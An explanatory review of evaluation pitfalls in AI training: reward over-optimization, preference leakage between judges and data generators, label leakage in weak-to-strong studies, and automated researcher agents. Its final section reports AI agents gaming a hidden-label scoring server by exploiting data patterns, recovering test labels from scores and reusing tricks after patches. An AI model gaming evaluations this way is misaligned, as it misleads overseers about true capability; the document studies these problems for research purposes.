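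Other signals need no gold score. Aouad and colleagues propose setting the KL limit from the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, which every developer knows. In their theory, the limit should grow like ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. But the developer doesn't know p. With 300,000 comparisons, the formula gives 12.6 if p is 1 and 8.0 if p is 0.01. Taken literally, these limits correspond to sampling about 800,000 answers and about 8,000, respectively. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

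Measurements taken during training may also warn that a proxy's scores are diverging from true accuracy. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. The judge's scores rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. As the two began to diverge, the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the reward is pushing the model to change, rose. Dai and colleagues saw a similar warning in the number of words that would have been out of place in the proxy's training data. Neither signal is certain to work elsewhere. Ackermann and colleagues caution that the gradient norm could mislead if the proxy is wrong in a region where its scores barely change.

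The proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons is the easiest signal to obtain, but the evidence that it predicts how well the proxy withstands optimization is mixed. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before judging. They did better in validation than models that gave only a verdict, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers used the reward models to train chatbots.

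### Do the rankings carry over?

Researchers can defend simulated raters by arguing that the raters only need to rank training methods correctly. A simulation may get every win rate wrong and still identify the best method, which developers can then use with human labels. AlpacaFarm is good evidence for this, at least for the methods it tested. But those methods all started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the trained models answered fairly simple instructions.

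The argument does not hold for every simulation. The single GPT-4 rater agreed closely with people but still changed the ranking of the two best methods. Human labels also changed the ranking of reward models in the robot experiments with Preference Transformer. Rankings seem to carry over when the simulation reproduces the right kind of human error, and researchers must collect some human labels to find out whether it does.

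The argument is weakest for methods meant to prevent over-optimization, because their value depends on how severe the problem is. Suppose a cautious method stops at d = 2.7 and a bold one at d = 5. The cautious method scores higher when b = 0.5 (1.36 against 0.98), but the bold one scores higher when b = 0.4 (1.78 against 1.63). A simulated rater that is too consistent could shift b by this much and reverse the ranking, even if it judged every finished answer correctly.

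A team could also choose the right method in simulation but the wrong settings for training with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues found that the suitable range of KL penalties differed between simulated and human feedback, partly because the proxy's scores were on a different scale.

AlpacaFarm assumes that the simulated rater is much more capable than the model in training. Dubois and colleagues say this will not hold for developers of the most capable models. Those developers can still run the experiment on smaller models, but then they must also assume that the ranking stays the same for larger ones.

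## Synthetic data graded by a related model

Developers also use language models to write training data for real chatbots, and they often grade those chatbots with the same models or closely related ones. This can raise a chatbot's score without making it better for its users. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare the same two chatbots, and each judge preferred the chatbot trained on that judge's output.

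### How models supply the data

Synthetic data are training examples that a model produced. For instruction data, a strong model answers a list of prompts, and a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate the answers. For preference data, one or more models write several answers to a prompt, and another model picks the better one. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all rated by GPT-4. Researchers often turn these ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer with one chosen at random from the other three.

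The main attraction of synthetic data is its price. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a human comparison cost at least a dollar in 2026 and a model's comparison less than a cent. Synthetic answers have largely replaced human ones in instruction data, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference data, academic studies find that synthetic labels work about as well as human ones, but leading developers still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage. The book's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisier but less biased than synthetic preference data.

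A developer who wants the best data and the best grader will often choose the same model for both. Li and colleagues looked at three popular benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. All three used GPT-4 as the judge and ranked models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which had been trained on the outputs of GPT models.

### The preference leakage score

Preference leakage occurs when a judge scores a student too highly because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of relatedness:

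- The judge and the data generator are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, either because developers fine-tuned it from the other or because they trained it on the other's outputs.
- Both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then trained three copies of Mistral-7B and three of Qwen-2.5-14B, one on each set of answers. They used the base versions because the chat versions might already have learned from other models' outputs. Finally, they paired trained copies of the same base model and had the models that had generated the training answers judge each pair's responses to 500 questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0.

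Let WR(i, j) be the win rate of student i according to judge j, where student i learned from model i. The preference leakage score (PLS) compares each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under both judges:

AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

PLS(i, j) = ½ × { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }

For example, suppose student A wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher, model A, is the judge and 50% when model B is. Its average is 55%, and its teacher's figure is 5 points, or 9.1%, higher. Student B wins 40% under model A and 50% under its own teacher, model B, so its average is 45% and its teacher's figure is 11.1% higher. The score is the mean of 9.1% and 11.1%, which is 10.1%. When the students are about evenly matched, the score roughly equals the difference in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same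 student, here 10.

In one of the real contests, on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o's Mistral student had a win rate against Gemini's student of 55.1% when GPT-4o was the judge but only 36.8% when Gemini was, so the choice of judge decided the winner. The score for this contest is 18.4%.

| Data generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
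| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |

*Preference leakage scores in per cent, averaged over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.*

The high scores are too large to be due to the choice of questions, but they depend on the judge's instructions. Rewording the instructions raised the Mistral score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

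A score near zero shows only that the two judges agree about the two students. GPT-4o and Llama may both be free of favouritism, or they may have similar preferences that users don't share. A high score doesn't show which judge is closer to the truth.

### What makes leakage stronger

Li and colleagues varied the experiment with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Experiment | Average score |
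|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6 |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, using the same prompts | 19.3 |
| The same, using new prompts | 22.3 |
| The judge is from the same series as the generator (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9 |
| The judge is from an older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8 |
| The generator only chose between pairs of answers | 5.2 |
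| The student saw four of the generator's answers in its prompt, without training on them | −2.7 |

*Scores in per cent.*

Leakage was almost as strong when the judge's preferences reached the student through an intermediate model. A developer can therefore use data from a model that seems unrelated to the judge without knowing that the model learned from it. The older judges' low score may be partly due to weaker judging, since a judge that often chooses at random pushes every win rate toward 50%, which limits how much favouritism it can show.

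Preference training leaked much less than training on the generator's answers. In this version, the students learned first from human-written answers and then from the generator's choices through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A choice between two answers contains far less of the generator's style than a full answer. But this was a single round of training on a fixed set of comparisons, so the 5.2% may not hold for long reinforcement learning runs against a judge's scores.

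Li and colleagues found that mixing in other data reduced leakage. They replaced part of the 30,000 answers with human-written ones or with answers from various other models, leaving between 10% and 70% from the original generator. The leakage score rose with the original generator's share, and they found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

Smaller students generally showed more leakage. Llama 3 students scored 26.8% with 1 billion parameters, 24.5% with 3 billion and 23.4% with 8 billion. But among Qwen-2.5 students, the 3-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 35.4%, compared with 31.1% for the smallest. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that appear in every answer, such as formatting.

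### Style, and attempts to correct for it

The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers. They were right between 30% and 53% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. But a small text classifier trained to tell which of the three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the answers did differ in recognizable ways.

To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had a third model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. The three reductions add up to more than the original score, so the features must overlap, or perhaps any rewriting by a third model helps.

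They also tried to correct the judge, using existing human-labelled comparisons that included answers from GPT-4's students. They measured how much more often the judge's errors favoured the related model than the other one, a gap that was initially 17.8 points. Warning the judge to be impartial left the gap at 18.3 and paraphrasing left it at 18.7, while asking the judge to reason step by step reduced it slightly, to 15.6. Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias raised it to 20.7. The only large improvement, to 7.3, came from using similar held-out examples to estimate a separate correction for each kind of comparison. This requires a developer to know which models are related to the judge, but most developers don't disclose their training data.

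### A standard that users do not share

Someone who learns translation from one professor's work will pick up the professor's favourite phrases. If the professor also marks the final exam, these phrases may earn marks that ordinary readers wouldn't give. Using new texts in the exam doesn't fix this, because the same professor still marks it.

Preference leakage is a privileged-information problem because synthetic answers written by the judge model contain information about its preferences, which is useful only while that model does the grading. After release, users judge the answers instead. Training on synthetic answers is not unfair in itself, since any developer can obtain them. A held-out test set protects against memorized answers but not against this leakage, because the student model has learned a style that the judge rewards on any question.

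Testing whether users disagree with the judges requires human labels. Li and colleagues asked three people to compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Compared with their majority vote, Gemini favored its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. Public rankings offer weaker evidence. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, than in the rankings based on users' votes, a small difference among some 40 models.

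*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses a stronger control. It measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same difference for six other judges to remove any bias that judges share in general. Some favouritism remained for most pairs of related models. The test covers judges grading answers from their own model or family, not from student models trained on their data.

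### Disputes over the size of the effect

Some apparent favouritism is only poor judging. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge is likely to struggle to grade answers to a question it can't answer itself. They replaced the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked whether the judge's preference changed. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% probability of being the better one, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. When they repeated four earlier studies, poor judging accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

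This criticism applies less to preference leakage. Both judges compare the same two models, and random errors pull their win rates toward 50%. Such errors could leave one judge's win rate closer to 50% than the other's, but they would not make GPT-4o and Gemini pick opposite winners. A student might still repeat its teacher's factual mistakes, which the teacher would then miss when judging. That would also inflate the score, but not because of style.

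DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found no leakage in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using up to 3,800 conversations written by Claude Sonnet 5, and had five judges score the models' answers. No judge met their criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. However, the criterion for the data source required a significant effect in both trained models, and the test used only 200 scenarios and no human grades. The judges also scored each answer separately, on scales with few levels, which could hide a slight preference that a direct comparison would reveal.

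Relatedness can also distort tests of the judges. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 judges on conversations written by another model. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other judges' ranks hardly changed, so the distortion was mostly limited to the model that wrote the test.

### Keeping the examiner out of training

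The most direct remedy is to use one model for training and an unrelated one for grading. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues did this in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) for a system that ranks children's stories by how well they reflect a given culture. One judge supplied the training scores, and a judge from a different model family supplied the final ones. The second judge was not used to train the system, tune the settings or prompts, or decide when to stop. This prevents the developers from selecting a model by the second judge's scores, which could make the system favor that judge's preferences.

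*CoEval* (2026) excludes any judge made by the same company as the model under test. This stops a judge from grading a model from its own family, but it doesn't rule out inheritance, because a judge from another company may have generated the tested model's training data.

A second judge can also check results after training. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning in which the same Gemini model supplied the reward and graded the final test. The trained model's average score on 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the test instead, the score rose from 0.772 to 0.795, a gain about 40% smaller. The second test used newly generated answers, so chance may explain part of the difference. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the new training method still did best on all four benchmarks when GPT-4.1 regraded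 the same answers. Such a check takes little compute because it requires no further training.

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) creates synthetic comparisons for training a reward model. A language model writes 64 answers to a prompt, an existing preference model picks the best and the worst, and the reward model learns from that pair. To grade the results, the researchers used GPT-4 and a separate rater trained on human preferences that they had kept out of the reward model's training. One competing method needed AI labels, which they got from Google's PaLM 2 so that training would not favour GPT-4's preferences.

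On summaries of Reddit posts, the synthetic pairs raised the reward model's agreement with held-out human choices from 70.9% to 72.5%. When the reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the independent rater preferred its choice to an ordinary summary 90.4% of the time, up from 85.2%. The synthetic pairs helped at least as much as adding a similar amount of human data. Pace and colleagues suggest that this is because the synthetic pairs came from the model they wanted to improve, while the human comparisons often involved other models' answers. The result therefore doesn't show that a model judges a given pair better than a person does.

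Other comparisons of synthetic and human labels also need checking for where the "human" labels came from. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) reports that an untrained Llama judge matched 67.75% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which came from GPT-4, while reward models trained on that dataset matched 73% to 74%. The paper presents this as evidence that AI judgements can differ from human preferences, but the result shows that training on GPT-4's choices makes a model better at predicting them.

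## Weak-to-strong training and the use of correct labels for tuning

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had small language models supervise large ones, as a stand-in for people supervising very capable AI systems. The large models usually ended up more accurate than their supervisors, an effect the researchers named weak-to-strong generalization. The study's correct labels had their clearest measured effect when the researchers used them to choose when to stop training.

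### A small model in place of a person

The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of a dataset. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels the other half, making some mistakes.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could achieve with perfect supervision.

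Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's position between the other two:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, reward modelling for chatbots, and 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions.

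| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even for very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size, which helped large students most |
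| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training on the responses without the preferences: 10 to 20 points more |

*The language figures are medians across datasets.*

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. In effect, it replaces each weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

The student's verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its weight in the training target, α, rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, but the student leans toward yes. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so training strengthens the student's view. Smaller students, which presumably have less knowledge of their own to rely on, did slightly worse with this method than with plain training.

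### How a small gap magnifies differences

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that finishes training at 70% has a PGR of (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.50. If it had reached 73% at an earlier checkpoint, reporting that checkpoint would give 0.65. The three extra points of accuracy add 0.15 to PGR because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points. If the supervisor were right 75% of the time, the gap would be 5 points, and the same three points would add 0.60.

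Results in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) show this effect. The paper compares its method with plain training on SciQ, a set of science questions, using the same student with two different supervisors.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Plain training | New method | Gain in accuracy | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 83.3 | 5.4 | 19 |
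| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 2.5 | 26 |

*Accuracies in per cent, gains in percentage points. The ceiling was 93.4% in both cases.*

The improvement in accuracy was less than half as large with the better supervisor, but the improvement in PGR was larger. A small gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling also magnifies chance errors. On 1,000 test questions, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is about 10 points of PGR when the gap is 9.6 points. Errors in the supervisor's score and the ceiling add to this. Readers therefore need the three accuracies as well as the PGR.

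### Where the correct labels enter

Burns and colleagues used correct labels in at least five ways, but only some of these could make their student model look better than the one a user would get without those labels.

| Use of correct labels | Can it affect the student? |
|---|---|
| Training the supervisor | Yes, through the quality of the weak labels |
| Training the ceiling | No, it only sets the scale |
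| Balancing yes and no answers | Yes, through the data and the confidence loss |
| Scoring methods during development | Yes, through the choice of methods and settings |
| Stopping training at the best moment | Yes, directly |

Training the supervisor this way fits the analogy, since the supervisor stands for a person who knows something about the task. But people who supervise work beyond their understanding will never have studied the correct answers, so they may make different kinds of mistakes.

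Balancing the datasets also required correct labels, though this is easier to overlook. When more than 55% of a dataset's answers were the same, Burns and colleagues dropped examples until yes and no were equally common. The confidence loss then relied on this balance, setting the cut-off for the student's verdicts so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as yes. Setting the cut-off this way had little or no effect in most cases but helped considerably in a few. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the share of yes answers from the supervisor's predictions, which a user could do without the correct answers.

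The effect of repeated scoring is unknown because nobody recorded what the researchers would have chosen without it. Burns and colleagues report in their appendix that they tuned settings only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets. Results on the other datasets are therefore much better evidence than results on those eight. The paper plots each dataset separately and identifies the eight by number, so readers can compare the two groups.

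### Stopping at the best moment

A student trained on weak labels often improves at first and then gets worse. Early in training, the labels mostly bring out what the student already knows about the task. Later, it also learns to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data and training, it would copy the supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often began to fall well before the student finished its first pass through the training data.

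A researcher with correct labels can measure accuracy throughout training and keep the best checkpoint. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the final checkpoint. A user without correct labels could stop when the student agrees best with weak labels on held-out questions, but this gave a PGR 10 points lower than stopping by the correct labels, or only about a third of the gain. On reward modelling, stopping by the correct labels added about 5 points, a large improvement on a PGR of roughly 10%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

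Burns and colleagues write that this kind of cheating "does not constitute a valid method", and they didn't use it for their main results. On language tasks, they used agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop training, and on chess and reward modelling they trained for a fixed time. They also tried stopping by the correct labels after the extra training on responses. On reward modelling, this gave a PGR of 30% to 40%, close to the results on the other tasks. A user without the correct labels could still benefit from the extra training, but not from the perfect stopping time.

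The confidence loss made the stopping time matter less. With a large gap between supervisor and student, correct labels beat weak labels as a stopping signal by 15 points under plain training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. The student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, so training for too long hurt it less. Using correct labels to stop every run would have raised plain training by about 10 points more than the confidence loss, making the confidence loss look less useful than it is. Correct labels can therefore distort a comparison even when every method has the same access to them.

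### Theories that depend on early stopping

In some mathematical models of weak-to-strong training, the student can't beat its teacher unless training stops early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses two simple networks that differ only in width. The narrow network, the teacher, learns from correct labels and makes errors only because it is too small. The wide network, the student, then learns from the teacher's predictions.

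Part of the student's error comes from what it hasn't yet learned of the truth, and this part shrinks as training continues. The rest comes from the teacher's errors and grows. If training never stops, the student's error equals the teacher's, but stopping earlier can make it much smaller. If the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's can fall to the order of 0.0001, and Oliveira and Paquette prove that no stopping time can improve on this order. The exact results rest on an approximation that closely matches their simulations.

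The right training time depends on how complicated the truth is, as measured by its degree. The time needed to learn a component grows roughly as d³ for degree 2 and d⁵ for degree 4, where d is the number of input dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the degree-4 component takes about 10,000 times as long. A developer who doesn't know the truth doesn't know its degree either. If the truth has components of both degrees, there may be no single time that suits both.

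If the teacher is large enough to learn every component, any stopping time within a wide window improves the student substantially, so a rough idea of the degree is enough to choose one. But if the teacher can't learn some component, no stopping time improves the student by more than a constant factor. This is discouraging for supervisors who don't understand a task, though the student in this model has no pretraining to help it fill in what the teacher missed.

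Early stopping matters less when weak labels are scarce. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) trained a student on labels from a teacher that was 85% accurate. With 75 labelled examples, the student stayed near the teacher's level. With 2,000, it surpassed the teacher even when trained until it fitted the labels. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training and then got worse. According to Oh and colleagues, early stopping was essential in earlier theory because that theory assumed unlimited weakly labelled data.

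They prove that, with abundant data, the student at some point in training agrees with every correct weak label in its training set and disagrees with every wrong one. Its rate of agreement with the weak labels then equals the teacher's accuracy on that set. A developer who knew that accuracy could use it to help decide when to stop training, but measuring it requires correct labels.

Even with a well-chosen stopping time, training on weak labels may not produce a correct model. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examines brief training on weak labels as a way to combine the pretrained model with those labels. It proves that, in its framework, the result does not generally converge to the correct function, because both sources are biased and mixing them doesn't cancel the biases.

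### Answers the student may have read

The student can also learn correct answers before the experiment begins, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. For example, the text used to pretrain the GPT-4 family very probably contained science questions similar to those in SciQ. The weak labels may then only elicit answers that people had already written down. No such text would exist for a task that no person can do, so these answers are research-only information. Excluding the exact test questions from training doesn't solve the problem, because similar questions can contain the same facts.

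The chess models had been trained on games by players rated at least 1800, well above a beginner's level. Some large students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than they had before fine-tuning. PGR doesn't measure this harm because it compares the student's performance with its supervisor's and the ceiling, but not with its own performance before fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on images to test whether leakage was necessary. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The students used DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. A larger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. Students can therefore surpass a weak supervisor without seeing labels in pretraining. But people recognise everyday objects easily, so the test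 doesn't show how well weak labels would draw out knowledge that no person has.

Language models seem to need pretraining to beat their supervisors. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of intermediate versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. Early versions failed to beat their supervisors, and later ones succeeded after a fairly abrupt change. In the paper's mathematical model, a strong network without pretraining fails even with correct labels. The ceiling is then below the supervisor, so PGR is meaningless. But the experiment doesn't separate leakage from more general learning, because training on more text both improves a model's representations and exposes it to more answers.

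### Choosing settings without the answers

Later studies often avoid choosing a stopping time by training for a fixed number of passes through the data, called epochs. Lang and colleagues trained every model for two epochs with the default settings of OpenAI's published code. All three of their datasets are among the 22 that Burns and colleagues used. Burns and colleagues number the datasets in their plots instead of naming them, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the three were among the eight used for tuning.

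In Lang and colleagues' method, a classifier predicts which questions the student can already answer. The student then learns from its own answers to those questions and from adjusted weak labels on the rest. The classifier needs correct labels, but they come from ARC, a separate set of science questions. Using these labels is fair if a user would also have easier questions with known answers. Lang and colleagues kept the method's four other settings the same in all experiments but did not explain how they chose them.

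The classifier's value depends on the new task resembling the old one. Given one question the student can answer and one it can't, the classifier ranked them correctly 79% to 89% of the time on the three datasets, but only 48% of the time on school mathematics, which is no better than guessing. A user with a hard new task would need correct labels to find out whether the classifier works on it.

The choice of method is another setting that can be tuned with correct labels. Lang and colleagues compared their method with six existing ones, including plain training and the confidence loss, on the three datasets with two supervisors each. Five of the six existing methods beat the other existing ones in at least one comparison. The confidence loss beat plain training by 15 points of PGR on SciQ with either supervisor. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it made the student worse than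 its GPT-2 supervisor, with a PGR of −11%. Someone who used the test labels to pick the best existing method each time would average a PGR of 39%, compared with 29% for a random choice and 33% for the single method that did best overall, though some of this advantage is luck. Lang and colleagues' own method averaged 45%, so its lead doesn't depend on using the test labels to pick a method.

Some measures can guide decisions without correct labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) look for examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can label correctly, and a hard one, which only the student can learn. Their algorithm sets aside examples on which the supervisor has low confidence. From the rest, it selects examples similar to those set aside, and it favours data sources where the selected examples are common.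 An automatic rule sets the cut-offs for confidence and similarity.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead measures how much of the strong model's internal representation lies outside the weak model's. Across 28 smaller language models as possible supervisors for Qwen-7B, this measure correlated strongly with the student's error. The researchers needed correct labels to establish the correlation, and anyone using the measure on a new task would have to trust that the correlation holds there too.

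Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that no such measure can work in every case. They describe two imaginary worlds with the same unlabelled data and the same predictions by every supervisor and student, but different correct labels. Training a student on the first supervisor's labels raises the average squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. A developer can't tell which world they are in by training more students and comparing their outputs. The best way to weight the two supervisors also differs between the worlds.

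A developer with even a small sample of correct labels can sometimes make choices that unlimited unlabelled data would leave open. Li and Cai show that, for m supervisors, the number of labels needed to choose the weights depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities (at most nine for ten supervisors), however large the student's representation is. The result covers students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, such as a simple model fitted to a frozen network's outputs. It does not cover full fine-tuning of a language model.

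## Automated researchers scored against hidden labels

Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development. In April 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave the same kind of work to AI agents. The agents never received the correct labels, but they could submit attempts as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those labels. Their best method came close to the maximum score, though results on other data were mixed. A second study, published that August, added several safeguards, all of which assume that researchers have a benchmark they can trust.

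### Nine agents and a scoring server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from the Qwen family of open models. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. The agents aimed to raise PGR, which measures what share of the performance gap a method closes between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels.

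Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion and had its own workspace, which contained no correct labels for the training or test data. The agents ran their own experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and reused one another's code. Within five days, after 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing costs, they reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports a separate run without the different starting points, in which the agents settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human result.

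The comparison was uneven because the two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and spent several times as many hours on the problem. The result is good evidence that a large automated search can find high-scoring methods, but it doesn't show that an agent's typical idea is better than a person's.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, tries to correct the supervisor's mistakes:

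1. The program asks the untrained strong model which of two responses is better. It varies the wording and the order of the responses, then combines the answers into a probability.
2. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of examples, such as those where the supervisor has little confidence. It does this without correct labels, by finding the error rates that make the supervisor's labels most probable.
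3. It combines the two estimates into a new label using Bayes' rule.
4. It trains the strong model on the new labels, uses the trained model to improve the error estimates, and corrects the labels again. It runs this cycle twice.

Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor, which is right 60% of the time on such examples, picks B. The odds in favour of A are then (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) = 2.67, or a probability of 73%, so the program chooses A.

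### How the labels shaped the result

Neither this program nor the other methods Wen and colleagues describe use correct labels. One method, which scored 0.93, relies partly on whether the model's preference stays the same when the order of the two responses is swapped. But the agents used the scores to decide which methods to keep, change or abandon, so the correct labels still influenced the outcome. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring essentially turned their test set into a validation set.

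In an extreme case, an agent trained a method with many random seeds, kept the model with the highest score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Suppose that true accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, and the agent tries 20 seeds per generation and can identify the best. The first winner then leads a typical seed by 1.87 points on average. If each generation starts with half of the previous winner's lead, the lead grows to 2.8 points in the second generation and levels off near 3.7. With a gap of 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, a 3.7-point lead adds almost 0.19 to PGR.

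The agents also exploited patterns in the data. When checking answers to math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On a similar coding task, agents grouped solutions by the language model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also wrote tests and ran the code, and they recovered some test labels from the scores.

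Some of these shortcuts would work for a user without labels, since anyone can count answers or run a program. But the experiment is meant to represent questions that people can't check, where there may be no program to run and a user wouldn't know whether to trust the most common answer. Wen and colleagues also tested the methods on questions chosen to differ from the training data, but this didn't expose the problem, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data did well on those questions too. They therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, where shortcuts were harder to find.

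None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks again.

Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks. Disqualification did not remove the effect of ordinary selection by score, which the rules allowed. The 0.97 is the highest score from a long search, so it probably includes some luck and some real improvements that the agents could not have identified without the scores. The size of either effect is unknown.

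### The methods on other data

As a stronger test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, allowing only the settings to change. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the best human-tuned result for code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

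These results are encouraging for the best method, because the original search used neither dataset. However, Wen and colleagues don't say how they chose the new settings. If they used PGR, the transfer also depended on correct labels, and someone with an unlabelled task might do worse. That person would also have little reason to expect one method to improve results on code and the other to worsen them, since both methods had worked on chat and mathematics.

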